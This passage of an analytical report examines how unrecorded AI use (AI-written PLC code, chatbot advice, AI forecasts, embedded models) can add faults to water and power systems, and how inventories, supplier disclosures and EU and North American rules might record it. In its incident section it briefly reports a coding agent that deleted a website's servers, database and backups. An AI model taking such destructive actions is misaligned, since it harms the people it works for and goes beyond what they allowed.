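AI therefore adds 0.30 faults a year, or about one every three years, raising the total from 1.50 to 1.80. The other 700 changes, which people write in either case, account for 1.05 faults in both totals.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 2 per cent of the AI drafts are faulty, they contribute 0.30 faults a year instead of the engineers' 0.45, and the unrecorded use makes the waterworks safer. But if 5 per cent are faulty and reviewers catch only 90 per cent of the faults in AI drafts, their contribution doubles from 0.75 to 1.50. Unrecorded use can add faults even when the model makes fewer mistakes than the engineers. With 2 per cent faulty and 90 per cent caught, the AI drafts contribute 0.60 faults a year, more than the engineers' 0.45.

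AI can also increase N, because an engineer who can get a routine in a minute may ask for routines she would not otherwise have written. If 2 per cent of the AI-written changes are faulty and 95 per cent of those are caught, the advantage over human authors disappears once N grows from 300 changes to 450.

This arithmetic is the same whether or not the AI use is on record. A missing record matters mostly because it can lower d. A reviewer who knows that a chatbot wrote a routine can look for the mistakes chatbots tend to make, such as a fixed wait where the program should read a sensor. And when one AI-written routine proves faulty, a plant can recheck the others only if it knows which ones they are.

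The formula gives the number of new faults a year, but exposure also depends on how long each fault lasts. If a fault in control code lasts eight years on average before somebody finds or replaces it, 0.75 new faults a year means about six in service at any time. If chatbot advice led to 0.75 wrong set points a year and each lasted for one eight-hour shift, the waterworks would run with a wrong set point for six hours a year.

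Embedded models need a different N. The fictional pH analyser checks a reading every second, or more than 31 million times a year, and a single wrongly rejected reading does no harm. Counting devices and model updates makes more sense, with e as the share of them that would mislead the controller for long enough to matter.

### What has been measured

Nobody seems to have published all four quantities for any of the routes. The table shows where partial evidence exists.

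| Route | N: changes or decisions | a: share shaped by AI | e: share with a hazardous fault | d: share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code | In change records, if the plant keeps them | Surveys count organisations, not changes | Benchmarks, which count all kinds of failure | Apparently unmeasured |
| Chatbot advice | SCADA logs record changed set points | Apparently unmeasured | Trials with doctors | Trials with doctors |
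| AI-generated analysis | Hard to define | Apparently unmeasured | Well studied for weather, little for reports | Apparently unmeasured |
| Embedded models | Asset registers list the devices | Suppliers know | Laboratory tests of some products | Apparently unmeasured |

The benchmark results can't be used directly as e, because PLCWorld's failures include machines that merely stood still, and its programs were first drafts. The dermatology experiment comes closest to measuring e and d together, but it used exam-style questions about skin disease.

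The human error rate is just as uncertain, because neither of the two PLC benchmarks had engineers do the same tasks. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) compares programs written by unaided people with programs written only by AI on the same measures. Researchers could make this comparison with PLC tasks, and their result could replace the 3 per cent in the example.

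Different guesses give very different estimates of how many AI-introduced faults reach operation. With 1,000 changes a year, an AI share of 10 per cent, a fault rate of 1 per cent and a catch rate of 99 per cent, one fault reaches operation every hundred years. If those percentages are instead 60, 10 and 80, 12 faults do so every year. The catch rate accounts for a factor of 20 in this range, more than either the AI share or the fault rate. A utility could measure its own catch rate by slipping a few known faults into test changes and counting how many its reviewers find.

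### One fault at many sites

The expected number of failures does not show whether they happen one at a time or all at once. If 100 waterworks each have a 1 per cent chance per year of a failure caused by an AI-related fault, there will be one failure a year on average, whether or not the sites have anything in common.

If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more sites fail in the same year is:

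`Sum of C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k), for k = 10 to 100 ≈ 0.000000076`

If each of 100 waterworks has a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that ten or more fail together is about 1 in 13 million. If the 1 per cent comes entirely from one shared fault that hits all the sites together, that chance is 1 in 100. Neighbouring towns can lend one waterworks a technician and some water tankers, but they can't help when all hundred fail.

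Real groups of plants fall somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers use the term "beta factor" for the fraction of a component's failures that comes from shared causes. If the beta factor here is one-tenth, each site has a 0.9 per cent chance of failing on its own and a 0.1 per cent chance of failing with all the others. The chance that ten or more sites fail in the same year is then about 1 in 1,000, which is still about 13,000 times the chance under full independence.

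A shared fault also needs a trigger. Suppose an integrator has installed the averaging routine, with its list of zeros, at thirty sites. If the PLCs restart on different days, the integrator can correct the other twenty-nine after the first overdose. But if a regional power cut makes them all restart on the same evening, all thirty lye pumps run at full speed for about five minutes.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

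Engineers at a hundred waterworks won't all use the same integrator or the same chatbot, so it matters whether different models tend to make the same mistakes. Software researchers have studied a similar problem in human programmers. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, independently written programs often failed on the same inputs.

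Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this on 12 language models, 224 programming problems and five programming languages. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number to expect by chance:

`Expected shared failures = F1 × F2 / T`

If two programs each fail 10 tests out of 100 independently, they should share one failure on average. Programs from different models shared far more failures than this, and programs from the same model shared even more. A vote among five programs raised average reliability only from 0.88 to 0.91. Groups of five achieved 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and groups drawn from a single model achieved less than 30 per cent. Changing the programming language or the prompt style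 helped much less than changing the model. When the researchers read the code, they found that even programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

Voting can still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI coding agents and found that groups of programs that voted were more reliable on average than single programs.

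Better models may not solve the problem, because the mistakes they still make may increasingly be the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They agreed substantially more often if both were accurate, or if they came from the same developer.

For AI-generated forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. The difference matters to a planner who averages three forecasts. If all three have errors of the same typical size and each pair has a correlation r, the average has this error, relative to a single forecast:

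`√((1 + 2r) / 3)`

The average is about 32 per cent more accurate than a single forecast when the correlation (r) is 0.2, but only 8 per cent more accurate when it is 0.77. The models studied were general language models, some of which have since been replaced, so the correlation between AI weather models could be quite different.

It is also unclear how far the programming results apply to plants. Nogueira and colleagues gave every model the same precise descriptions of contest problems. Engineers at different plants ask for different things in different words, which should make the resulting faults less alike. However, their requests are usually much vaguer than contest problems, and two models may fill the gaps with the same convenient assumption, such as that a valve always opens within five seconds. Using different chatbots at different plants probably reduces the risk of a shared fault,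 though by less than one would expect from the number of brands.

### The CrowdStrike update

The best-known recent example of a common-cause software fault is a 2024 CrowdStrike update, which did not involve an AI error. CrowdStrike's security software runs on its customers' computers and compares activity there with patterns typical of attacks. The company released an update to these patterns for Windows on 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems then kept crashing and restarting.

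CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a type of pattern that had 21 fields, when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare them with. For months this made no difference, because the 21st field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never looked for a 21st value. The July update was the first to require a specific match in that field, so the software tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

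Several checks missed the mismatch. The developers' 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field. The tool that validated new patterns was built on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values, so it approved the update. The first few releases in the field had gone well. The gripper program had the same weakness, since its AI-written properties repeated the code's misreading of a signal, but in this case people made the wrong assumption.

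CrowdStrike's product contains AI models, but the company says the faulty content was separate from them. An investigator who attributed the crash to AI just because the product contains it would have blamed the wrong component.

CrowdStrike had also released the update without a staged rollout, in which a small group of machines gets a new version first. If a first stage had covered 1 per cent of the affected systems, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. The company has since introduced staged rollouts and lets customers choose when to install such updates. A waterworks could ask the maker of its pH analyser for both, whether or not the analyser contains a model.

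### The incident record

None of the following cases is a confirmed instance of AI harming critical infrastructure through one of the four indirect routes, but each comes close in some respect.

The most worrying figures come from hospitals. Acclarent's TruDi system shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The company had sold it for about three years before adding a machine-learning algorithm. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries before the change and has received at least 100 since. Two stroke victims have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries.

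These numbers can't show that the AI was at fault. The later period is longer, more hospitals may have been using the device, and publicity about AI may have prompted more reports. Babel's summary of the investigation adds that FDA reports are not designed to establish causes, and that Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the device, says there is no credible evidence of a link. Acclarent also advertised the AI, so many hospitals presumably knew the device used it, which makes this case closer to formal deployment than the fictional analyser is.

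The closest reports on AI-written code come from general software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report suggesting that four in five organisations have had an outage because of such code. This figure counts organisations, so one that had a single short outage counts the same as one that had fifty long ones. People can also disagree about the cause of an outage, even within one company. IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* (2026) reports that an internal Amazon briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, listed generative AI as a contributing factor in a series of outages. Amazon replied that only one outage was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated code.

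AI Incident Database's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) is a developer's account of how a coding agent, acting with its user's permissions, reportedly deleted the servers, database and backups of the website DataTalks.Club. An agent in a PLC engineer's session could do comparable damage, though this incident involved a website, not critical infrastructure.

In August 2026, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts to attack Siemens PLCs in the energy and water sectors, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026). These incidents fall outside the four routes because they are attacks.

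### The November outages

A series of US outages in November 2026 raised the question of AI's role in infrastructure failures. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for about four and a half hours. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported the same day that officials blamed old equipment, not the agency's new AI system.

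Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) later attributed the failure to a badly installed router combined with a flaw in a fibre-optic line. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, a contractor's technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, couldn't get the router to configure itself, did not realise that the line was faulty, and forced the installation through, which set off a flood of signals across the network. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that the flood disrupted radio and radar feeds at 17 of the country's 22 air traffic control centres, although 68 routers of the same model were already running without trouble.

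In this case, officials quickly asked about AI because the FAA had a new system that everybody called AI. At a waterworks with an empty AI inventory, nothing would prompt anyone to ask. There is no sign that anyone asked a chatbot how to configure the router, but if someone had, the explanation of the ground stop would read the same.

Other outages that week affected Microsoft's email service, several large banks and a classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA). AI may have played a part in these, though not by writing faulty code. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a newspaper report, based on three unnamed sources, that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the outages on hurried patches for flaws that AI had found. Stanciuc's outlet had not verified this. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) gives a similar account of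 the bank and NSA outages from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team, but notes that it is hard to divide responsibility between the AI that reports the flaws and the people who approve the patches. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the causes remained unclear and that the director of national intelligence saw no indication that the outages were related.

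If the patching explanation is right, AI-generated analysis shaped decisions about what to install and how fast. The banks reportedly ran the AI models on their own systems, so their use was at least partly formal deployment. A water utility that never uses AI but installs whatever its suppliers send would be affected indirectly. The Straits Times reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. It also quotes a security executive who says emergency patches often go into core systems without full testing.

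In the formula, N rises while d falls. Suppose a utility installs 100 patches a year, 1 per cent of them would disrupt something, and its tests catch 95 per cent of those. On average, one bad patch then gets through every 20 years. If the utility installs 1,000 patches a year and has time to catch only 80 per cent of the bad ones, two get through every year. The share of faulty patches is the same in both cases, and people may have written all of them. Leaving the flaws unpatched would also be risky, because attackers can use AI to find them too.

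### Little harm, or few questions about AI?

The lack of confirmed cases in power and water might mean that the indirect routes do little harm. There may be few AI-written routines in service, operators may check what chatbots tell them, and the usual tests may catch most of the remaining errors. Or cases may have gone unrecognised because investigators stop once they find a failed pump or a wrong set point.

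Existing incident databases can't show how much exposure unrecorded use adds. Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that incident counts don't measure risk unless one also knows how common the systems are and what share of incidents people report. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) adds that the main databases are voluntary and define incidents differently. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but most of its reports contained only basic information. The database's round-up for May to July 2026 includes robotaxis, humanoid robots and public-warning systems (AI Incident Database, 2026). The AI is usually obvious in cases like these, but nobody would report a problem with forty lines of Structured Text as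 an AI incident without knowing that AI had written them.

A rough calculation shows how much a lack of cases can reveal. Suppose the indirect routes cause ten harmful events a year in a country's power and water systems. Somebody investigates half of them, one investigation in ten asks about AI, half of those find evidence of it, and half of the findings become public:

`10 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 public cases a year`

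That is one case in eight years, and the chance of seeing none in three years is about 69 per cent. With 100 harmful events a year, that chance falls to about 2 per cent, and with 1,000 to practically zero. These results rest on invented percentages, but if those are roughly right, frequent harm is unlikely, while a handful of unrecognised events each year is quite possible. Serious accidents are investigated more thoroughly, so the absence of public cases is better evidence against deaths than against small overdoses that an operator quickly corrected.

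Investigators could make the record more informative by asking about AI. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, argues that incident responders there must examine prompts, model outputs and the permissions of AI tools. In the calculation above, if investigators asked about AI in every investigation instead of one in ten, ten harmful events a year would produce more than one public case a year. Several years without a public case would then be real evidence that the harm is small.

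Even a perfect investigation record would reveal little about common-cause faults that haven't yet been triggered. If a shared fault has a 1 per cent chance each year of hitting all 100 waterworks, the chance that nothing happens is 97 per cent over three years and 90 per cent over ten.

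## Inventories and rules that could record indirect use

To find indirect AI use before it causes problems, a utility can search several kinds of records, some of which it already keeps.

### Where each route leaves traces

| Record | AI-written code | Chatbot advice | AI-generated analysis | Embedded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change logs | The change, but not what wrote it unless the form asks | The new set point, but not the reason | Only a change that follows from it | A new device or firmware version |
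| Code provenance labels | Yes, if the tool or engineer adds one | No | No | No |
| Network logs | Contact with an AI service from a company computer | The same, but nothing from a private phone | Only if staff produced it in-house | Traffic to the supplier's servers, if there is any |
| Staff interviews | Yes, if engineers remember and feel safe | Yes, on the same conditions | Rarely, because staff may not know | Rarely, for the same reason |
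| Supplier questionnaires | Code from integrators and manufacturers | Only a contractor's own use | Yes, if the consultant answers fully | Yes |
| SBOMs | The component, but not normally its author | No | No | Yes, if the supplier lists it |

A code provenance label is a note in or beside the code that records who or what wrote it, with which tool and when. An assistant inside an engineering tool could add the label automatically, but an engineer who pastes code from a browser would have to type it. Anyone can delete the label later, and it becomes hard to interpret after several people have edited the code. An easier substitute is to add a question to the change form asking whether an AI tool wrote or altered any of the code.

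Network logs provide circumstantial evidence of indirect use. They might show that an engineer's computer contacted a chatbot at 14.05, and the change log might show that she downloaded a new program to the PLC at 14.40, but she may have asked the chatbot about something unrelated to the program.

Interviews are the best way to find out whether operators use chatbot advice, since an operator's phone leaves no record on the plant's network. NAES, a company that serves power plants, advises grid compliance teams to start by finding out where staff use AI and which decisions it may influence. An interviewer will probably learn more from "How did you write this block?" or "Who makes this forecast?" than from "Do you use AI?", because people disagree about what counts as AI and may suspect the question is a trap.

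### What an SBOM lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, typically with each one's supplier, name, version and dependencies. The SBOM for the fictional pH analyser might list an operating system, a network library and "noise classifier 2.4". The water utility would learn from the last entry that the analyser contains a trained model, which the order form did not mention.

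CISA and its partner agencies treat AI systems as software, so they want an SBOM for AI to have the same minimum elements as any other. They also point to a paper by the G7 cybersecurity working group on extra elements that could describe AI systems. Extra elements would be useful because a buyer can't tell from a name and version number, for example, that the training data came mostly from plants on lakes.

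A software bill of materials (SBOM) may not list an AI model at all. A trained model consists largely of numbers, and if the manufacturer compiles them into the firmware, a program that generates SBOMs automatically may not recognise them as a component. An SBOM also describes only one version of the software. If the software rebuilds its models on site, as GE Vernova's turbine tuning does, the model listed may no longer be the one running.

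Chatbot advice that leads an operator to change a setting can't appear in an SBOM because it never becomes part of any software. AI-written code becomes part of the software, so the SBOM may list the component that contains it, for example "dosing library 3.1", with its supplier's name. The entry looks the same whether a developer or a language model wrote the library. The author field names whoever compiled the SBOM, not the code's author. The plant's own PLC program probably has no SBOM, since nobody sold it as a product.

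### What operators should demand of suppliers

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners asks operators to negotiate contracts in which suppliers describe in detail the AI features in their products. Suppliers should also provide a software bill of materials (SBOM) and explain where the models come from and where they run. As well as disclosing ordinary security flaws, suppliers should tell customers about any signs they find that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

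This notice could matter more than the SBOM. Suppose one waterworks reports that its pH analyser froze at 7.5 after a switch to stronger lye. The manufacturer might quietly retrain the model for the next release, but a notification clause would require it to tell its other customers about the problem while they were still using the old version.

The agencies also want a data policy that covers whether the supplier may train its models on the plant's data, and a contract that gives the operator control over AI features and specifies when they can be switched on or off. An off switch helps only if the plant can run without the feature. Turning off the analyser's noise filter, for example, may make the lye pump start to speed up and slow down again, so the technician should try this on a quiet day before an emergency makes it necessary. The agencies also ask for a way to return any process that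 uses AI to conventional automation or manual control.

These demands concern AI embedded in a product. An integrator who wrote a PLC program with a chatbot could truthfully answer that the program contains no AI. To find out about AI-written code, the utility would have to ask separately, for example, which parts of the delivered code an AI tool wrote and how the integrator tested them. It would also have to ask consultants how they made their forecasts.

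### Estimating what the searches missed

Any search for hidden use will miss some of it. Investigators can estimate how much by running two separate searches and applying capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals when they can't catch them all.

Suppose a group of waterworks wants to know how many routines in its PLCs were written by AI. One team interviews engineers in confidence and finds 40. A second team, which hasn't seen the first team's list, compares network logs with change logs and finds 30. Twelve routines are on both lists, so the interviews caught 12 of the second team's 30, or 40 per cent. If they also caught 40 per cent of all the AI-written routines, the total is:

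`40 × 30 / 12 = 100`

Together the teams found 58 different routines (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves an estimated 42 unseen. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the total a 95 per cent range of roughly 65 to 130, using a standard approximation.

The method assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a routine on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. Hidden AI use probably violates this assumption. An engineer with a company licence will talk about using AI and leave traces in the network logs, while one who breaks a ban by using it on her private phone will do neither. If there were another 60 routines of the second kind, the teams would still find 40 and 30 routines, with 12 on both lists, and would estimate 100 when the true number was 160. If some staff at a plant have reasons to hide their use, the estimate is therefore better read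 as a minimum.

The same error arises if the second team sees the interview results and looks hardest at the routines they list. If this raised the overlap from 12 to 20, the estimate would fall to 60.

The estimate can also be too high. If the interviews took place mainly at small plants and only the large plants kept network logs, the overlap might be 3 and the estimate 400. False finds also raise the estimate. If 10 of the second team's 30 routines came from engineers who had asked the chatbot about something else, and all 12 matches were genuine, the correct calculation would be 40 × 20 / 12, or about 67.

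A third search would help test for some of these problems. But the teams have to match individual routines between lists, so the interviews can't be fully anonymous, which may make engineers say less. The method also works poorly for chatbot advice, because it is hard to think of a second search that would find a conversation on a private phone.

### The EU AI Act

Few guardrails have emerged for AI in critical infrastructure, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The most detailed one on the way is the EU's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that the provider of such a system must assess and reduce risks, write technical documentation and register the system. Registration would create a record of it.

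The high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. After a postponement in 2026, the rules for these components start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. These dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. According to the note, the standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards meant to help companies comply.

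The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret "safety component" narrowly. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes systems that only inform, support or optimise. The operator must also be an entity that its government has formally identified as critical under a separate directive. These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

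An embedded model is the most likely to fall under the rules. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, counts an AI pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system as high-risk. The fictional pH analyser looks similar, especially since the high-pH cut-off relies on it. However, the classification depends mainly on the purpose the manufacturer states, and this manufacturer might say that the model only removes noise. Under the draft guidelines, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The fictional plant has no backup, which strengthens the case for high-risk status.

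The analyser could still fall outside the rules. A small waterworks may not be on its government's list of critical entities. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are also exempt unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A town that runs its own waterworks may well count as a public authority, so the exemption might not apply to it.

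Some embedded models could instead qualify under the product rules, which have a broader test. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of an AI system that improves combustion in a household gas appliance. It can count as a safety component even if its maker describes it purely as an efficiency feature, because a failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide.

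The rules mostly do not cover AI-generated forecasts. The Commission's examples exclude forecasts of energy demand, and even a forecast of grid imbalances that could mislead market players and affect grid stability, because the link to possible harm is indirect. By this logic, the rules would not cover the load forecast in the two-degree example, even if the error led to customers being disconnected.

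The draft guidelines are less clear about maintenance scores. They include AI that detects a need for maintenance if skipping the work could directly endanger the infrastructure and people, but their examples exclude a predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines because separate safety systems keep working. A contractor's maintenance ranking of transformers could be included or excluded.

The draft's examples for anomaly detection are even harder to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data and supports shutdown decisions is high-risk, but one whose findings a human operator checks is not, because it only enriches the operator's decision-making. Most control-room software that flags anomalies seems to fit both descriptions. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 June 2026, and the final version may draw the line more clearly.

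A chatbot is high-risk if its intended purpose includes a high-risk use. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this can happen when a provider markets a general system for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can also take on the provider's duties. A utility that connected a chatbot to its lye pump as an emergency stop would risk taking on those duties. An operator who only asked a chatbot about an alarm probably would not, since the guidelines' examples exclude assistants that only make recommendations.

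The averaging routine is outside the Act, however these questions are settled. An AI system must infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and the routine only adds up 600 readings and divides by 600. The chatbot that wrote the routine is an AI system, but it isn't a component of the waterworks.

### North American grid standards

The CIP standards protect the North American wholesale power grid against cyberattack, and US and Canadian regulators enforce them. They don't cover waterworks. According to a practitioner's post on Energy Central, an online community for the power industry, nearly all of the standards predate generative AI and contain no provisions for or against it.

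The NERC CIP standards could still lead utilities to record some indirect use of AI without identifying it as AI. CIP-010 requires operators of the more important control systems to authorise and document configuration changes, including changes to custom software. If an engineer installs an AI-written script in such a system, there should be a record of the script and of who approved it, but the standard doesn't require the record to mention the chatbot. According to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*, CIP-013 requires utilities to manage risks from vendors, products and services. A utility could use it to ask vendors about embedded AI models, but one that never asked could presumably still comply.

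New versions of both standards take effect in Ontario on 1 July 2028, according to the *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026) from the IESO, the province's grid operator. A newer standard, CIP-015-1, requires monitoring inside the networks of important control systems. Energy Central's *CIP-015-1 Is Approved* reports that US regulators approved it in June 2025, with a compliance deadline in October 2028. This monitoring might reveal a device that contacts its supplier's AI service. It would not reveal an engineer using AI to write code on an office laptop outside the monitored network, or an operator using it on a phone. A weather forecast that a planner buys is not a control system, so it probably falls outside all three standards.

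### NIST's planned profile

On 7 April 2026, NIST announced a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which will adapt its voluntary AI risk framework to sectors such as power and water. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes the plan in two pages. No draft seems to have followed, as the NIST programme page, updated on 30 September 2026, doesn't mention one. NIST is also revising the underlying framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. The planned profile is separate from NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which covers cybersecurity and reached a preliminary draft in December 2025.

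The planned profile should help most with embedded models. Sheh and Stanley want more visibility across the AI supply chain, and one of their examples is a diagnostic assistant that uses an AI bill of materials to make its recommendations traceable. All their examples are AI systems that an operator would knowingly install, such as monitoring software, robots and digital twins. They don't mention ordinary code written by a chatbot. But they ask the industry about emerging uses of AI, governance problems and gaps in existing guidance, so a utility or integrator could still propose that the profile cover such code.

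CISA's definition of AI is too broad to help find such code. It includes ladder logic, so the averaging routine would count as AI even if an engineer had written every line by hand. The safety standard IEC 61508 comes closest to recording this kind of use because it has rules on tools, but most AI-written PLC code will probably be outside the safety programs it covers.

### Bans, approved tools and amnesties

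A ban on chatbots is easy to write, but it gives staff a reason to hide what they do. The formula for faults that reach operation can show how this might backfire. In the earlier invented example, AI drafted 300 of 1,000 changes a year, checks caught 95 per cent of the hazardous faults, and 1.80 faults a year got through. Suppose a ban halves the AI drafts to 150, but engineers now conceal them, so reviewers catch only 85 per cent of the faults in those drafts:

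`AI-written: 150 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 1.125`

`Written by people: 850 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 1.275`

The total rises to 2.40 faults a year. If reviewers still caught 95 per cent of the faults in concealed drafts, it would fall to 1.65, and the ban would have worked. The ban breaks even at a catch rate of 93 per cent for those drafts, so even a small loss of openness could cancel the benefit.

It is not known whether banning AI leads utility staff to hide their use of it. BlackFog's survey of unapproved AI use doesn't separate people who defied a ban from those whose employers had no policy.

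The usual alternative is to provide an approved tool. An engineer with a company account can use AI without breaking a rule, and the utility can keep her prompts. But approval alone doesn't record which prompt produced which routine, and people may keep using their own chatbot if the approved one is slow or refuses too many requests. Approval may also increase the amount of AI-written code. No published study seems to compare hidden use at utilities with and without an approved tool. A large operator could make this comparison by introducing the tool at half its sites first and running the two searches at all of them before and after.

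There also seems to be no evidence on amnesties for hidden AI use at utilities, but aviation has a precedent. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reported them promptly. Using a forbidden chatbot is usually intentional, so a utility would have to be more lenient than the FAA. It could promise not to punish anyone who declares an AI-written routine by a certain date, while still putting the routine through the normal tests. The promise would be less effective if the regulator could fine the utility for what its staff declared, so the regulator may have to make a similar promise.

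A rise in declarations after an amnesty could reflect more honesty or more use. The date each routine entered service would help distinguish the two.

### The burden on small utilities

Getting disclosures from suppliers takes time that a small utility may not have. If its only technician sends questionnaires to 20 suppliers and spends two hours on each, she will use a full working week and may not understand all the answers. CISA can tell operators to demand transparency, but a small utility has little power to insist on a contract clause, because a manufacturer that sells thousands of analysers can refuse a customer that buys only one.

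It would be more efficient for the manufacturer to publish one set of answers for each product and firmware version. Large customers could require this in their contracts, and small ones could then read the answers for free. The EU rules may have a similar effect. The draft guidelines note that any operator may choose to buy systems that meet the high-risk requirements, even if its government has not identified it as critical. A small waterworks could therefore ask for a compliant analyser and get its documentation.

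Pendleton and colleagues argue for acting soon, before AI is so deeply built into infrastructure that changes become prohibitively expensive. This argument suits embedded models because a utility has most influence over a supplier before it signs the order, and an analyser may then stay in service for many years. AI-written code is also easier to record when it is new. An engineer can answer a question on the change form in a few seconds on the day she pastes in the code, but five years later she may have left.
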